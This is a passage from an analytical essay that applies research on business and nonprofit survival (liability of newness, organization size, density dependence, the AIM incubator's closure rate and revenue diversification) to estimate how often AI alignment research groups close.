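New businesses become less likely to close as they age. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) tested whether this is also true of publicly traded companies, using data on more than 25,000 in North America between 1950 and 2009. It counted the year a company first reported sales in a financial database as its birth and the year it stopped reporting them as its death.

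If the hazard is a constant $\lambda$, the number of survivors falls exponentially, and the time it takes half of the companies to disappear is

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}.$$

An exponential curve fitted the data well in every business sector the researchers examined. On that curve, a company that had been on the market for thirty years would be as likely to disappear in the coming year as one that had been there for five. The half-life was about ten years.

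The estimate depended on how they treated companies that were still alive in 2009. Using only companies that appeared and disappeared within the sixty years gave a half-life of about seven years, but this excludes the longest-lived companies. Dividing all the deaths by all the company-years, including those of the survivors, gave a hazard of 0.058 a year and a half-life of almost twelve years. Two methods that don't assume a constant hazard gave half-lives of 10.5 and 10.8 years.

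The seven-year figure shows why the average age at which alignment groups closed would be a very poor guide to how long the typical group will last. Most alignment groups are about five years old or younger, so those that have closed must have closed young.

The constant hazard is only an approximation. Fewer companies disappeared in their first few years on the market than it predicts, perhaps because selling shares to the public had left them with plenty of cash. The approximation also fails for very old companies. Daepp and colleagues calculate that at a hazard of 10% a year, about 4,500 out of 100 million companies would survive 100 years and none would survive 200. Yet several companies are more than 200 years old, and the Japanese company Kongo Gumi, reputedly founded in 578, lasted until it went into liquidation in 2006.

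This is consistent with the falling risk of closure among new businesses, because a company that trades on a stock exchange has usually survived the years in which most weak businesses close. The study is therefore little evidence of whether an alignment group becomes less likely to close between its first year and its fifth.

It also counts mergers and acquisitions as deaths, though they are not closures, and they make up 45.1% of the total. Bankruptcy accounts for 4.5% and liquidation for 3.5%. Counting only bankruptcies and liquidations as closures gives a rate of about 0.5% a year. Another 43% of the deaths fall under "unlisted" or "other", and counting all of those too would raise the rate to about 3%. So public companies, which have a reputation for short lives, may close no more often than charities do.

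### How closely an alignment organization resembles a startup

Like a startup, an alignment organization often starts with two or three people and an untested idea. If one founder leaves, there may be nobody who can do that person's job. Both also receive money in instalments. A startup with eighteen months of cash and a research group with an eighteen-month grant each need more funding by a certain date. Most of the risk of closure falls around that date, but an annual closure rate spreads it evenly over time.

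Startups and nonprofits both employ people who could earn good money elsewhere. A startup can offer shares that will be worth something only if the company succeeds, which gives an engineer a reason to stay through a bad year. A nonprofit has no shares to offer. Its researchers may stay because they believe in the work, but they have little other reason to stay if they lose confidence in the research agenda.

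Having no customers could raise or lower a research group's closure rate. A startup that can't find customers usually has to change or close, while one that finds them can eventually do without its investors. A research group doesn't need customers to survive, but it also has no sales to fall back on if its funders leave.

When a startup raises money, it also has to agree with investors on a share price, and a fall in that price is hard for anyone involved to ignore. If nobody will buy shares at any price, the company runs out of money. A grant renewal sets no such price. A foundation can renew a disappointing group's grant at the same level, out of patience or because the research is hard to judge, and the group's staff may never learn that its reputation has fallen. This should let weak research groups last longer than weak startups.

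Acquisitions make the closure rates of startups and nonprofits harder to compare. Suppose a larger company wants the eight engineers at a struggling startup. It may buy the whole company, pay something to the founders and investors, and announce an acquisition. If an AI company wants the eight researchers at a struggling nonprofit, it can hire them without buying the organization, since the nonprofit's leaders can't sell it for their own profit. The nonprofit then closes. In both cases eight people have moved to a bigger employer, but only the nonprofit is counted as a closure.

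Closure rates for new businesses seem too high to apply to most alignment groups, though they may be less misleading for a group that is still on its first grant and depends on one funder.

### Charities from an incubator

Some charities start out much as startups do. Ambitious Impact (AIM), a London incubator formerly called Charity Entrepreneurship, researches ideas for new charities, mostly in global health and animal welfare, then recruits founders to carry them out. According to Coefficient Giving's *How One Incubator Has Helped Launch 50 High-Impact Nonprofits* (2026), founders test ideas and potential partners during an eight-week program, and about 85% of participants secure funding for their first year. The seed grants are small, between $50,000 and $200,000 as of 2023.

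Charities can find it harder to raise money after their first year. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Trustees’ Annual Report* (2025) describes a funding gap for charities between 12 and 36 months old, and AIM has arranged $500,000 a year for three years to help fill it.

In the 2026 interview, AIM's chief executive, Samantha Kagel, said that about 25% of its organizations shut down in their first two years. That is much closer to the rate for businesses than for charities. The 2013 business cohort lost 31% of its businesses in two years, while a young nonprofit with an exit rate of 2% to 4% a year would have a 4% to 8% chance of disappearing in that time.

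The number of charities is small, so chance could explain some of this. If 40 of them had been running for at least two years and ten had closed, the true two-year closure rate could plausibly be between about 14% and 40%. Even 14% is well above the expected rate for ordinary young charities.

AIM doesn't appear to see the closures as a problem. Kagel said the number "could be higher", and that AIM wants a charity to shut down if it isn't meeting its benchmarks, so that its money and staff can go to better projects. Her example was the Maternal Health Initiative, whose founders collected their own data and found the evidence behind the idea was weaker than it had looked. In other cases the idea seems sound but the team fails, often because the co-founders fall out.

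This makes AIM's charities a useful intermediate case between nonprofits and startups. They have no shareholders and can't be sold for profit, yet many close early, apparently because the incubator and the founders are willing to close charities that get poor results. Closing gives AIM's founders the chance to work on something more effective, while the leaders of most charities gain little from it.

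It is much less obvious what benchmark would justify closing an alignment research group than a health charity. A health charity can measure within a year or two whether its program changes what patients do, but a theoretical research agenda might produce nothing usable for five years and still be a reasonable bet.

Most of the data on AIM's results comes from AIM itself. Charity Entrepreneurship's *After launch. How are CE charities progressing?* (2023) estimated that 40% of AIM's charities matched or exceeded the most cost-effective charities in their fields, 40% were in a steady state, and 20% had shut down or might. AIM had launched 23 charities at the time. Some readers found the success rate implausibly high, noting that the charities were young and that the post was also advertising the program to applicants.

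Joey Savoie, AIM's co-founder, replied that the bar for success was lower than for startups, because a charity spending $1 million a year could count as a success, while an investor would consider a company that size too small to matter. He guessed that perhaps one in 25 of the charities had a significant chance of growing as large as the most valuable startups. One could therefore say that 20%, 60% or 96% of the same charities had failed or were likely to, depending on whether failure means closing, falling short of the best in the field, or staying small.

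There is outside evidence for some of the charities. By the time of the 2025 report, the charity evaluator GiveWell had funded nine of them, almost 20% of those launched. AIM also publishes a list of external reviews, but Charity Entrepreneurship calls it more of a sample than a comprehensive summary, and the youngest charity on it dates from 2021. Giving What We Can writes in *AIM* that it knows of no direct evaluation of the incubation program itself. The interview with Kagel isn't independent, because Coefficient Giving's main backer, Good Ventures, supplied about 45% of AIM's income in the year to March 2025.

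The closure rate is probably more reliable than the claims about impact, because it is much easier to tell whether a charity has closed than whether it is among the best in its field. But the rate is hard to check from what AIM publishes. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Track Record* lists founders by launch year, from 2016 to 2025, without saying which charities have since closed. The 2026 interview refers in one passage to 50-odd charities that the program has launched, and in another to 50-odd that are still active. A list of every charity with its launch date and any closing date would show the closure rate and whether the risk of closing falls after the second year, as it does for businesses.

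## Why young and small organizations close more often

New businesses and charities are most likely to disappear in their first few years. Most are also small then, so some of the apparent liability of newness could be a liability of smallness, the extra risk that small organizations face compared with larger ones of the same age.

The reason young organizations close more often matters to anyone deciding whether to support one. If organizations become less likely to close as they learn, a funder who gets a group through its first three years lowers its risk of closing from then on. But if young organizations close more often simply because fragile ones tend to fail early, the same money may only postpone a closure.

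### Stinchcombe's four reasons

Stinchcombe thought people in new organizations are at a disadvantage because they have to learn new roles. "New organizations, especially new types of organizations generally involve new roles," he wrote, in a passage quoted in *Liability of Newness*. A new operations manager at an established institute can ask the previous one how payroll works or look through the files, but the first operations manager at a new four-person group has no predecessor to learn from.

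A new organization also has to define its roles. A new research group, for example, has to settle who decides that a paper is ready and who can tell a founder that an experiment isn't worth the computing bill. Until it does, people will do some jobs twice, leave others undone and argue about both.

His third reason was that the staff of a new organization are often strangers who must rely on each other before they know whether they can. Yang and Aldrich argue that founders who have worked together before can bring shared habits. Alignment research is a small field, so its founders may be more likely than most to know each other already.

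Lastly, a new organization lacks ties to the people it hopes to serve. Clients already know its established competitors, and Singh and Lumsden write that one key reason new organizations fail is that they cannot win those clients away. A research group may have no clients, but it needs funders, job applicants and other researchers to take it seriously, and all of them could choose an older group instead.

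Learning and inventing roles should be hardest for new kinds of organization. A new restaurant can hire a cook who already knows what a cook does. In 2021 hardly anyone had run a nonprofit that studied AI control. Some people now have, so a similar group that opens today should have less to work out.

Hannan and Freeman gave a related explanation in 1984. They argued that modern societies favor organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they did. An organization can do this only if it can repeat its own procedures, which becomes easier with age. But established procedures are also hard to change, so on this theory organizations become both less likely to close and more rigid as they age. Singh and Lumsden describe a study of health maintenance organizations, which provide medical care for a fixed fee. In that study, older nonprofits took longer than younger ones to convert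 to for-profit status after a radical change in their environment.

The habits that reassure a funder could also keep a research group working on an agenda after that agenda has stopped producing results.

### Does the risk fall from the first day?

In 1983, Freeman, Carroll and Hannan tested for the liability of newness, the higher risk of closing that young organizations face, among American labor unions, semiconductor manufacturers and newspaper publishers. They found it in all three, though the pattern depended on whether an organization dissolved or merged into another. They also found extra risks for small organizations and for big ones. The effect of age remained after they accounted for size, so young organizations seem to be at risk for reasons other than being small.

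Later work on American national unions between 1836 and 1985 again found that the risks of disbanding, merging with an equal and being absorbed by a larger union each fell steadily with age. Singh and Lumsden conclude that most of the evidence supports the liability of newness, but note that the pattern differs between populations of organizations.

Most of the disagreement is about the first months. Brüderl and Schüssler studied firms registered with the chamber of commerce in Munich and found that the risk of closing rose at first and then declined. Researchers call this a liability of adolescence. The usual explanation is that founders can pay their bills from the firm's starting resources for a while, whether or not the business is working, and don't yet have enough evidence to give up. The more money they start with, the longer this period lasts.

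Yang and Aldrich looked for this honeymoon in their panel of 1,030 businesses that people were still setting up. The founders gave interviews every year until 2011. Yang and Aldrich counted a venture's age from the month its founders began working on it. If a founder had given up, the interviewer asked whether anyone else was still involved. Only 8% said yes, so in most cases the venture had ended too.

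They found no honeymoon. The risk of termination fell from 3.1% a month at the start to 1.5% by the fortieth month. If those monthly risks had lasted a year, they would have ended about 31% and 17% of ventures respectively. The peak in Munich was 1.8% a month, or about 20% a year, which happens to be close to the share of new American businesses that close in their first year. (Yang and Aldrich also give their own highest risk as 2.6% a month, which doesn't match the start of their curve, but it is still well above the Munich peak.)

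The late start of the Munich records could explain the difference, since those firms had already survived the months before registration.

But this doesn't rule out a honeymoon period for organizations that begin with money. More than half of the ventures in Yang and Aldrich's sample had a single owner, and many founders of new businesses still have another job. Someone planning a shop in the evenings can drop the idea at any time, but a research group that opens with an eighteen-month grant has salaries covered for that long, and its founders have promised the funder that they will do the work.

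Suppose that 1% of research groups on their first grant close in their first year, 15% close in their second, when the grant runs out, and 5% close in their third. Anyone who observed them for only the first year would conclude that young research groups rarely close. A field with many groups on their first grant can therefore have a low closure rate for a year or two without being stable.

### Starting the clock in the right place

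Yang and Aldrich also had to deal with survivorship bias, which affects any study of alignment organizations. Some ventures in their survey had been going for months or years before the first interview. Ventures that failed before they could be interviewed never entered the sample, so counting those earlier months as time at risk would make the failure rate look too low.

The solution is to count each venture only from the date when researchers began to observe it, while still recording its true age. A venture that began in January 2004 and had its first interview in January 2006 would count toward the estimated risk of closing only from its third year.

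If a directory of alignment groups published in January 2025 lists ten that opened in January 2021, and one of them closes during 2025, the data cover about ten organization-years, all at age four. That gives a yearly closure rate of roughly 10%, with a very large margin of error. Counting the years since 2021 would give almost fifty organization-years and a rate of about 2%, but it would leave out any groups that opened in 2021 and closed before the directory was published. Someone would have to find those groups before the earlier years could be used.

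### Older organizations

The risk of closing may eventually rise again as organizations age. The economist Joachim Wagner and his co-authors studied business establishments in West Germany from 1975 to 2006. Those up to five years old were substantially more likely to disappear than older ones. The risk kept falling until ages 15 to 18, then rose.

Singh and Lumsden describe an argument that as organizations age, vested interests harden, members grow more alike and notice less of what is happening outside, and long-standing relationships limit what the organization can change. These weaknesses need not hurt an organization while its surroundings stay the same. For example, a newspaper with excellent printing presses and loyal advertisers was in a strong position until readers moved online.

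Closure rates can also rise with age because of differences between generations. If establishments that opened in the 1950s were in industries that later declined, they would be old and at high risk of closing in the 1990s, but because of their industry rather than their age.

Most alignment organizations are far too young for this pattern to matter yet. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at 26, is past the age at which German businesses were least likely to close, but there is no good reason to expect a research charity's risk of closing to change with age in the same way.

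### One model for all the patterns

Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos tried to explain why some populations show risk that falls from the start, while others show a honeymoon or a late rise. In their model, an organization begins with an endowment and builds up or runs down its stock of organizational capital according to how well it performs. The more capital it has, the lower its risk of failing. In a simplified form,

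$$K_{t+1} = K_t + p_t,$$

where $K_t$ is the stock at time $t$ and $p_t$ is what the organization's performance adds or takes away.

Capital in the model includes more than money, but money is a simple example. Suppose three research groups each start with enough money to operate for 18 months. Group A raises more than it spends from the first day, so its risk of closing starts falling immediately. It has 22 months of funding after one year and 26 after two.

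Group B raises nothing in its first year while it learns how to do the research and explain it. By the end of that year it has only six months of funding left, and its risk of closing has risen sharply. Then it publishes something good, new grants bring its funding back up to 12 months and later to 20, and its risk falls. This rise and fall matches the pattern in Munich.

Group C does as well as Group A for a decade. Then its methods go out of date, it stops attracting new grants and it begins to spend its savings, so its risk of closing rises.

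In the model, an organization's performance just after founding, and how that performance changes, depend partly on how intense the competition is. If most organizations in a population perform adequately at once, their risk of closing should therefore fall from the start. If most begin badly but have savings, the population should show a honeymoon period in which few close.

The model is a sensible way to reconcile the studies, but because it can produce any of the three curves, finding one of them doesn't test it. To test it, researchers would have to measure early performance first and then use it to predict which curve a population will follow. That would be difficult in alignment research, because people in the field disagree about which groups are performing well.

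### When fragile organizations leave first

The closure rate in a group of organizations can fall with age even if no organization becomes safer. Suppose that half of 1,000 new organizations are sturdy, with a 2% chance of closing each year, and the other half are fragile, with a 20% chance. Outsiders can't tell which are which, and no organization learns anything, so each one's yearly chance of closing stays the same.

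| Age in years | Sturdy organizations left | Fragile organizations left | Average chance of closing in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 11.0% |
| 5 | 452 | 164 | 6.8% |
| 10 | 409 | 54 | 4.1% |
| 20 | 334 | 6 | 2.3% |

The average begins at 11%, halfway between 2% and 20%. After five years, two thirds of the fragile organizations have gone but only a tenth of the sturdy ones, so the average for those remaining is

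$$\frac{452 \times 2\% + 164 \times 20\%}{616} \approx 6.8\%.$$

Judged only by the total number of closures each year, this looks just like a liability of newness. The same totals could occur if all 1,000 organizations were alike and had steadily improved.

The difference hardly matters for a forecast. If all we know about an organization from this population is that it is five years old, 6.8% is the right estimate of its chance of closing in the next year. But the difference matters a great deal when deciding whether to support an organization. If a donor rescues a fragile organization at age two, it is still fragile at age five, and its chance of closing in the next year is then 20%, not the 6.8% average.

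Jovanovic's model of business entry and exit, which Harrison and Laincz adapted for charities, is partly a theory of this kind.

Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring how organizations differ at the start. *Organizational Mortality of Small Firms* (Preisendörfer and Voss, 1990), for example, examines the effects of founders' age and human capital (skills and experience). No study can measure everything that makes one group of founders better than another, but statistical models can allow for unmeasured differences by assuming that each organization has its own hidden level of risk. Because an organization closes only once, the results then depend partly on how the researcher assumes those risks are distributed.

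Singh and Lumsden report that Hannan estimated models of this kind and still found that risk fell with age. This is some evidence that individual organizations become less likely to close as they age, or at least that sorting doesn't explain all of the decline.

Yang and Aldrich found more support for this when they compared what founders had at the beginning, such as savings and management experience, with what they did later. Only a few starting conditions lowered the risk of failure. Raising more money, setting up routines and gaining recognition from outsiders mattered much more. They measured routines by whether the owners had taken steps such as beginning a business plan, signing an ownership agreement or hiring an accountant. They measured recognition by whether the venture had registered with the government or joined a trade association. These later steps still predicted survival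 after Yang and Aldrich accounted for whether a venture had any revenue and whether it covered its costs.

The starting conditions predicted less than we would expect if a venture's fragility were fixed and visible from the start, so the later activities probably helped. But some of their apparent effect must come from founders responding to good prospects. Founders may hire an accountant, for example, because they can already see that the venture will last. The average venture also attracted about $33,000 in its first year and $62,000 afterwards, and people don't usually put more money into something they expect to abandon.

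### The supposed danger of age nine

The Nonprofit Quarterly analysis appears to contradict all of this. It called nine the most "dangerous" age, with 18,955 closures, about 6% more than at ten, the next most common age. Ages six to fifteen accounted for 31% of all closures.

These counts depend on how many organizations are alive at each age as well as on how risky that age is. The hazard rate at age nine would be the 18,955 divided by the number of organizations that had reached that age.

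Suppose a country has 100,000 three-year-old charities and 200,000 nine-year-old ones, because people founded twice as many nine years ago as three years ago. If 5% of the three-year-old charities close, that is 5,000 closures. If 3% of the nine-year-old charities close, that is 6,000. More nine-year-old charities would close, even though each three-year-old charity was at much greater risk.

The revocation delay and the 2011 purge also distort the recorded ages. Neither the count nor its peak is a reason to think that a nonprofit is especially likely to close around age nine.

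### Why size protects

Singh and Lumsden found strong support, with few exceptions, for the "liability of smallness", the idea that small organizations are more likely to close. The risk of closing also fell with size among the establishments in the German study and among Harrison and Laincz's charities.

Some of the standard explanations apply only to businesses. For example, tax rules have sometimes encouraged the owners of small firms to sell to larger ones. This has no parallel for a charity, and it would lead to acquisitions rather than closures. Other explanations apply to charities too. Small organizations have more trouble raising money, are more burdened by regulation, and can't offer employees the long-term security and internal promotions that large ones can.

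Reserves probably matter most. Savings let a group survive a rejected grant application and try again, instead of having to lay people off before the next decision arrives. Small organizations are less likely to have had the chance to build up reserves, though a small organization could hold as many months of reserves as a large one.

Small groups also depend on particular people. Suppose a research group would close if it lost either its research lead or the person who raises its money, and each has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year. The chance that at least one leaves is

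$$1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%.$$

A larger group might have two people who can do each job. It is in trouble only if two people who do the same job both leave in the same year. The chance of that is about 2% if departures are independent, but they often aren't, since people who quarrel with a director or get offers from the same company may leave together. Having a second person for each job therefore protects a group less than the 2% figure suggests, but it still helps a lot.

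Fixed costs put small organizations at only a modest disadvantage. If accounting, insurance and legal work cost $80,000 a year, they take 16% of a $500,000 budget but under 2% of a $5 million one. When income falls by 30%, the small group's money for research falls by 36% and the large group's by about 30%. Staff cuts are a bigger problem because they remove whole positions. The small group's $150,000 loss might mean losing one of its three researchers, and that person might be the only one who can run the experiments.

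Being small has some advantages too. A four-person theory group with no computing bill can live on one modest grant, or on its founders' savings for a few months. An experimental group with forty staff needs millions of dollars a year, and perhaps only a handful of donors could replace a large grant that ends.

Part of the association between size and survival also arises because a group's prospects affect its size. Donors give more to groups they expect to last. A group in trouble usually shrinks before it closes, so a study that measures size one year before closure will show that small groups are at greater risk, even if the trouble caused the shrinking. It would be better to compare the risk for groups that started small with the risk for those that started large.

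### How many similar organizations there are

An organization's risk of closing may also depend on how many others are doing the same thing. According to the theory of density dependence, which Hannan proposed in 1986, this risk falls at first as the number of similar organizations grows, then rises as more are added.

The first organization of a new kind has to persuade funders and potential staff that it should exist. As similar organizations become more common, people stop asking what they are for, and closure becomes less likely. But these organizations also compete for the same money and people, and beyond some point the competition outweighs the benefit of familiarity.

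If $N$ is the number of similar organizations and $h$ is the hazard rate, a simple version is

$$\ln h = a - bN + cN^2,$$

with $b$ and $c$ both positive. The risk is lowest when $N = b/(2c)$. With $b = 0.01$ and $c = 0.00005$, that is at 100 organizations, where the risk is about 39% lower than it would be for a pioneer. At 200 it is back where it began, and at 300 it is about four and a half times as high.

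Singh and Lumsden consider the evidence for this curve strong, particularly from studies designed to test it on labor unions and breweries. But it did not hold in some populations. Among telephone companies, more competitors made failure more likely even in what seemed to be the early years. Among voluntary social service organizations between 1970 and 1982, the results contradicted both halves of the prediction.

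Carroll and Hannan replied that such studies lacked data from the beginning of the population's history, when growing familiarity should help most. That could explain why a study missed the early fall in risk but, as Singh and Lumsden point out, not why the later rise was missing too. This failure matters to anyone interested in charities because, of these populations, voluntary social service organizations are the most similar to them.

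More recent evidence does suggest that crowding hurts charities. Lee and Sullivan (2025), in *Exploring the Dynamics of Human Service Nonprofit Dissolution*, studied American human service nonprofits from 2007 to 2018, controlling for county characteristics that stayed constant. Nonprofits were at greater risk of dissolving where there were more of them, and those with more resources were at lower risk. Lee and Sullivan expected that managing resources well might shield a nonprofit from conditions in its county, but found no sign that it did.

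Lee and Sullivan's result fits the rising half of the curve, as one would expect for human services, a field donors have long understood. Crowding could also be partly a symptom of a county's worsening problems, which lead people to start more charities and may also strain existing ones. The study controls for economic and social conditions, which should remove some of this effect but perhaps not all of it.

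It is hard to say where alignment research is on such a curve. There were about seventy technical AI safety groups in 2025, and the foundations that fund them no longer find the idea strange. A new group still benefits from the credibility that earlier ones built, but it also asks the same few donors for money. Counties are irrelevant here because a group in London and a group in Berkeley can compete for the same grant and the same researcher.

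A simple count also gives a three-person nonprofit the same weight as the safety team of a large AI company. Some ecologists instead weight each organization by its size, so that bigger ones exert more pressure. That seems more realistic for a field in which a few companies can outbid everyone else for staff. But Singh and Lumsden report that small choices about how to build such models change the results a good deal.

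Carroll's theory of resource partitioning is more encouraging for small organizations. When a few large generalists dominate the center of a market, they leave room at the edges, and specialists there become safer. For example, big brewers that all sell similar lager leave small breweries free to sell unusual beer. By analogy, if the AI companies concentrate on safety problems in their own products, small nonprofits might do better by working on theory or on problems that no company wants to take on. Singh and Lumsden say the evidence seems to support the theory, but that evidence concerns organizations that sell to customers. A nonprofit that specializes in neglected problems is safe only if some donor cares about those problems.

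Crowding may also have a lasting effect. Carroll and Hannan proposed that organizations founded in crowded times remain more likely to close for as long as they exist. They spend their early years competing for resources instead of building sound procedures, and they may settle into a marginal specialty that can't support them well. If so, groups founded during a boom would close more often later because of when they started, not because of their age or the people who run them.

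### Recognition from outsiders

Some of Stinchcombe's reasons are internal, because people must learn to work together, and others are external, because the organization must win outside support. Singh, Tucker and House (1986), in *Organizational Legitimacy and the Liability of Newness*, studied a population of voluntary social service organizations to find out which matter more.

The results fit the outside explanation better. An organization was less likely to die once it had a community directory listing or a charitable registration number, or if it had started with a larger board. Most internal changes made no difference to the death rate.

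The result plausibly shows the value of legitimacy, meaning that outsiders accept an organization as a proper one, because a directory listing doesn't itself improve anyone's work. It could also have other explanations. A registration number may bring donations as well as respect, and a larger board may include more people who can give or raise money. Competent founders are also more likely to complete the paperwork for registration and listing.

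Yang and Aldrich found that both routines and outside recognition helped businesses survive, so the contrast looks less sharp. They may have found this because they followed businesses from an earlier stage. Founders have to agree on how to run a business before its directory listing matters.

Singh and colleagues found that one internal change, replacing the chief executive, did lower the death rate. They suggest that a new leader may help an organization adapt. This is somewhat reassuring for small research groups whose founders leave, but an organization counts as having replaced its chief executive only if it found a successor. A group whose founder resigned and whose board couldn't find anyone else would appear in the data as a closure. The finding is therefore better evidence that it helps to have a board that can hire a successor than that it helps to lose a founder.

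### The Minneapolis panel

Hager, Galaskiewicz and Larson combined several of these ideas in a study of nonprofits alone. They followed 229 organizations in the Minneapolis area from 1980 to 1994. Of these, 73 exited, but only 37 of those had closed.

How much a nonprofit's age affected its survival depended on its funding and its use of volunteers. This fits the idea that an organization's ties to outsiders affect its chances of surviving, since funders and volunteers can help keep it going or withdraw their support.

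With 37 closures, though, the details can't be very firm. Dividing the organizations by age (young or old) and by volunteer use (many or few) leaves an average of about nine closures in each of the four groups, so two or three more or fewer in one group could noticeably change the apparent effect. An alignment group is also unlikely to run on volunteers, and its unpaid supporters are more likely to be academic collaborators and advisers.

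The totals may be more useful than the finding about age. If all 229 organizations were present at the start, about 2.7% of those remaining exited each year and about 1.4% closed. Unlike the tax records, these figures separate closures from other exits, and closures were about half of the total. If the same were true of young research nonprofits, an exit rate of 2% to 4% a year would mean a closure rate of 1% to 2%. Closures could well be a larger share of their exits, because a merger requires a partner who sees something worth taking over, and a group with two staff and one unfinished paper may not have much to offer.

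## Dependence on a few donors

Many alignment groups get most of their income from one or two foundations. If the largest funder stops giving, a group may have to replace more than half of its budget within a few months. This ought to make closure more likely. Dozens of studies examine how a nonprofit's income affects its financial health, but most count types of income rather than donors, so they are weak evidence about a research group that depends on one foundation.

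### Types of income and numbers of donors

Revenue diversification is how evenly a nonprofit's income is spread over different types. Lu and colleagues use four types: contributions, fees for services, investment income and everything else. If $r_i$ is the share of revenue that comes from type $i$, their index is

$$D = \frac{1-\sum_{i=1}^{4} r_i^2}{1-\frac{1}{4}}.$$

The index is 0 when all the money is of one type, because the squared shares then add up to 1, and it rises to 1 when the money is split equally among the four types and the squared shares add up to a quarter. A charity that gets half its income from donations and half from fees scores $(1-0.5)/0.75 \approx 0.67$.

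Foundation grants, government grants and gifts from individuals all count as contributions. A research group funded entirely by contributions therefore scores 0 whether it has one donor or a hundred.

The same arithmetic can measure donor concentration if we apply it to donors instead. If $d_j$ is the share of donated income that comes from donor $j$, then

$$C = \sum_j d_j^2,$$

which is 1 for a group with a single donor and 0.01 for one with a hundred equal donors. The two measures can give very different pictures of the same group.

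| Where the money comes from | Revenue diversification, $D$ | Donor concentration, $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| One donor | 0 | 1 |
| A hundred equal donors | 0 | 0.01 |
| Four donors giving 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% | 0 | 0.42 |
| One donor giving 80%, and fees for the other 20% | 0.43 | 1 |

By the usual index, only the group with fees is diversified at all, but it would lose 80% of its income if its donor left. The group with a hundred donors scores 0, even though it could lose any one of them without much trouble.

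The index came to nonprofit research from economics, where it measures how much a few companies dominate a market. Hung (2019), in *Knowledge Advancement in Nonprofit and Public Management Research*, describes how Tuckman and Chang adapted it in 1991 as one of four signs of financial vulnerability. They reasoned that a rise in one source of income could offset a temporary fall in another. That argument applies to donors as well as types of income, but types of income are much easier to count from tax returns.

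*The Adoption and Use of the Hirschman–Herfindahl Index in Nonprofit Research* (Chikoto, Ling and Neely, 2016) shows that grouping funding sources into broad categories can hide differences in concentration. In its example, one organization receives $1, $49 and $50 from three sources, and another receives $25, $25 and $50. If a researcher merges the first two sources, both organizations have a concentration of 0.50. With the sources kept separate, the figures are 0.49 and 0.375, so the second organization is more diversified.

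They then calculated the index for 103,701 American nonprofits using three, four, seven and thirteen categories. The broader categories often made the relationship between concentration and financial health look weaker. But even the thirteen categories are types of income rather than separate donors, and one of them, "direct public support", combines gifts from individuals with grants from foundations.

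### Mixed results from earlier studies

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies, appeared in 2019. Hung and Mark Hager combined 40 studies and found that nonprofits with more diversified revenue were in better financial health on average. The effect was statistically significant but small. Lu, Lin and Wang combined 23 studies and found that diversification had a negligible effect on financial vulnerability. They also found that nonprofits with more concentrated revenue tended to have greater financial capacity, meaning more money and assets.

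Hager and Hung call the findings "messy and conflicting" in a Nonprofit Quarterly article about their results. According to Hung, about half of the studies support diversification and half support concentration. Hager and Hung point out that researchers have used "financial health" to mean revenue, growth, volatility, assets, operating margins and survival, among other things. The average effect across these measures can be close to zero even if diversification affects each of them, since it might, for example, help organizations survive but slow their growth.

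Studies of particular kinds of nonprofit also disagree. *Does revenue diversification predict financial vulnerability among non-governmental organizations in sub-Saharan Africa?* (Despard, Nafziger-Mayegun and colleagues, 2017) found that organizations with four or more types of revenue were 87% less likely to be financially vulnerable than those with only one. But *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services*, which covers 11,335 organizations from 2003 to 2020, found that diversification harmed financial health.

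The African result is probably too large to come from diversification alone. An organization that can win a government contract, run a business and attract foreign grants is likely to be well managed, and good management would protect it anyway.

The disagreement may arise partly because the type of income matters more than how evenly it is spread. Researchers compared 50 British charities that had closed by 2015 with 103 that were still operating. On average, the closed charities had received about 60% of their income from grants, and the survivors less than 25%. Concentrated income predicted closure, but not significantly once the researchers controlled for the shares of income from grants and donations. Charities that relied more on grants were less likely to survive. Those that relied more on donations were more likely to survive, as Hager and his co-authors also found in Minneapolis.

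The researchers found the closed charities through news reports, so their sample may not be typical. Still, grants are probably riskier than donations, because a grant ends on a known date and the funder may not renew it, whereas a thousand people who each give $50 a month are unlikely to stop at once. Alignment groups get most of their money from grants. American studies that put grants and donations in one category can't detect this difference.

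### What predicted dissolution in national data

Lu and colleagues studied dissolution directly, starting with tax data on 578,290 American charities for 2005 to 2015. After they removed charities with missing or implausible figures and those whose status they couldn't verify, 272,729 remained, of which 9,663 dissolved.

They used a Cox proportional-hazards model, in which each feature of a charity multiplies its risk of dissolving:

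$$h_i(t) = h_0(t)\,e^{x_i\beta}.$$

Here $h_0(t)$ is a baseline risk that can vary over time in any way, $x_i$ is the list of charity $i$'s features, and $\beta$ holds the coefficient for each feature. The features included size, age, debt, field of work and conditions in the charity's county.

The coefficient on diversification was −0.5319 in the simpler model and −0.5078 in the fuller one. Since $e^{-0.5078} \approx 0.60$, an organization at the top of the index had about a 40% lower risk of dissolving than one at the bottom, if everything else in the model was the same.

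Few charities differ by that much. A more typical difference, one standard deviation of the index (0.283), goes with a risk about 13% lower. In the model, being seven years older goes with about the same reduction. For a charity with the study's average risk, this would be a drop from about 0.7% a year to about 0.6%.

An alignment group with 97% of its income from grants and 3% from bank interest scores about 0.08. Including the model's separate effect for investment income, the interest would lower the group's risk by about 2% compared with having only grants. Adding a second foundation would not change the risk in this model. The study is good evidence that charities with several types of income last longer, but it doesn't show how many donors an alignment group needs.

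Charities that earned more than half of their revenue from fees had about a 6% lower risk than the others. Charities that got a larger share of their revenue from investments had a higher risk, which is surprising, since investments should help a charity through a bad year. Lu and colleagues suggest that charities with investments may have less reason to control their costs. Some of these charities may also have been losing donations already, which would make investment income a larger share of their remaining revenue.

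Lu and colleagues also used the fuller model to test whether a charity can spend too little on overhead. As the share of a charity's budget spent on either pay or fundraising increased, its risk of dissolving fell and then rose. The risk was lowest when the two together made up 26.4% of total spending. They argue that charities below this point have weak infrastructure, while those above it look wasteful and lose support.

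The average charity spent only 5.3% of its budget on pay and 1.7% on fundraising, far below the turning point. The pay figure is so low because it comes from a line on the tax form that covers only officers, directors and key employees. A research institute isn't in danger just because it spends 70% of its budget on salaries. If the result applies to alignment groups at all, it is a mild argument for paying someone to raise money.

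Lu and colleagues warn that their results are correlations. They measured income a year before each outcome, which rules out some cases where an approaching closure changed a charity's income, but many charities decline for longer than a year. If a declining charity shut its paid training program three years before it dissolved, having few types of income would appear to have contributed to its closure. The average charity in the data was also 23 years old, much older than most alignment groups.

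### Why concentrated income can help a group grow

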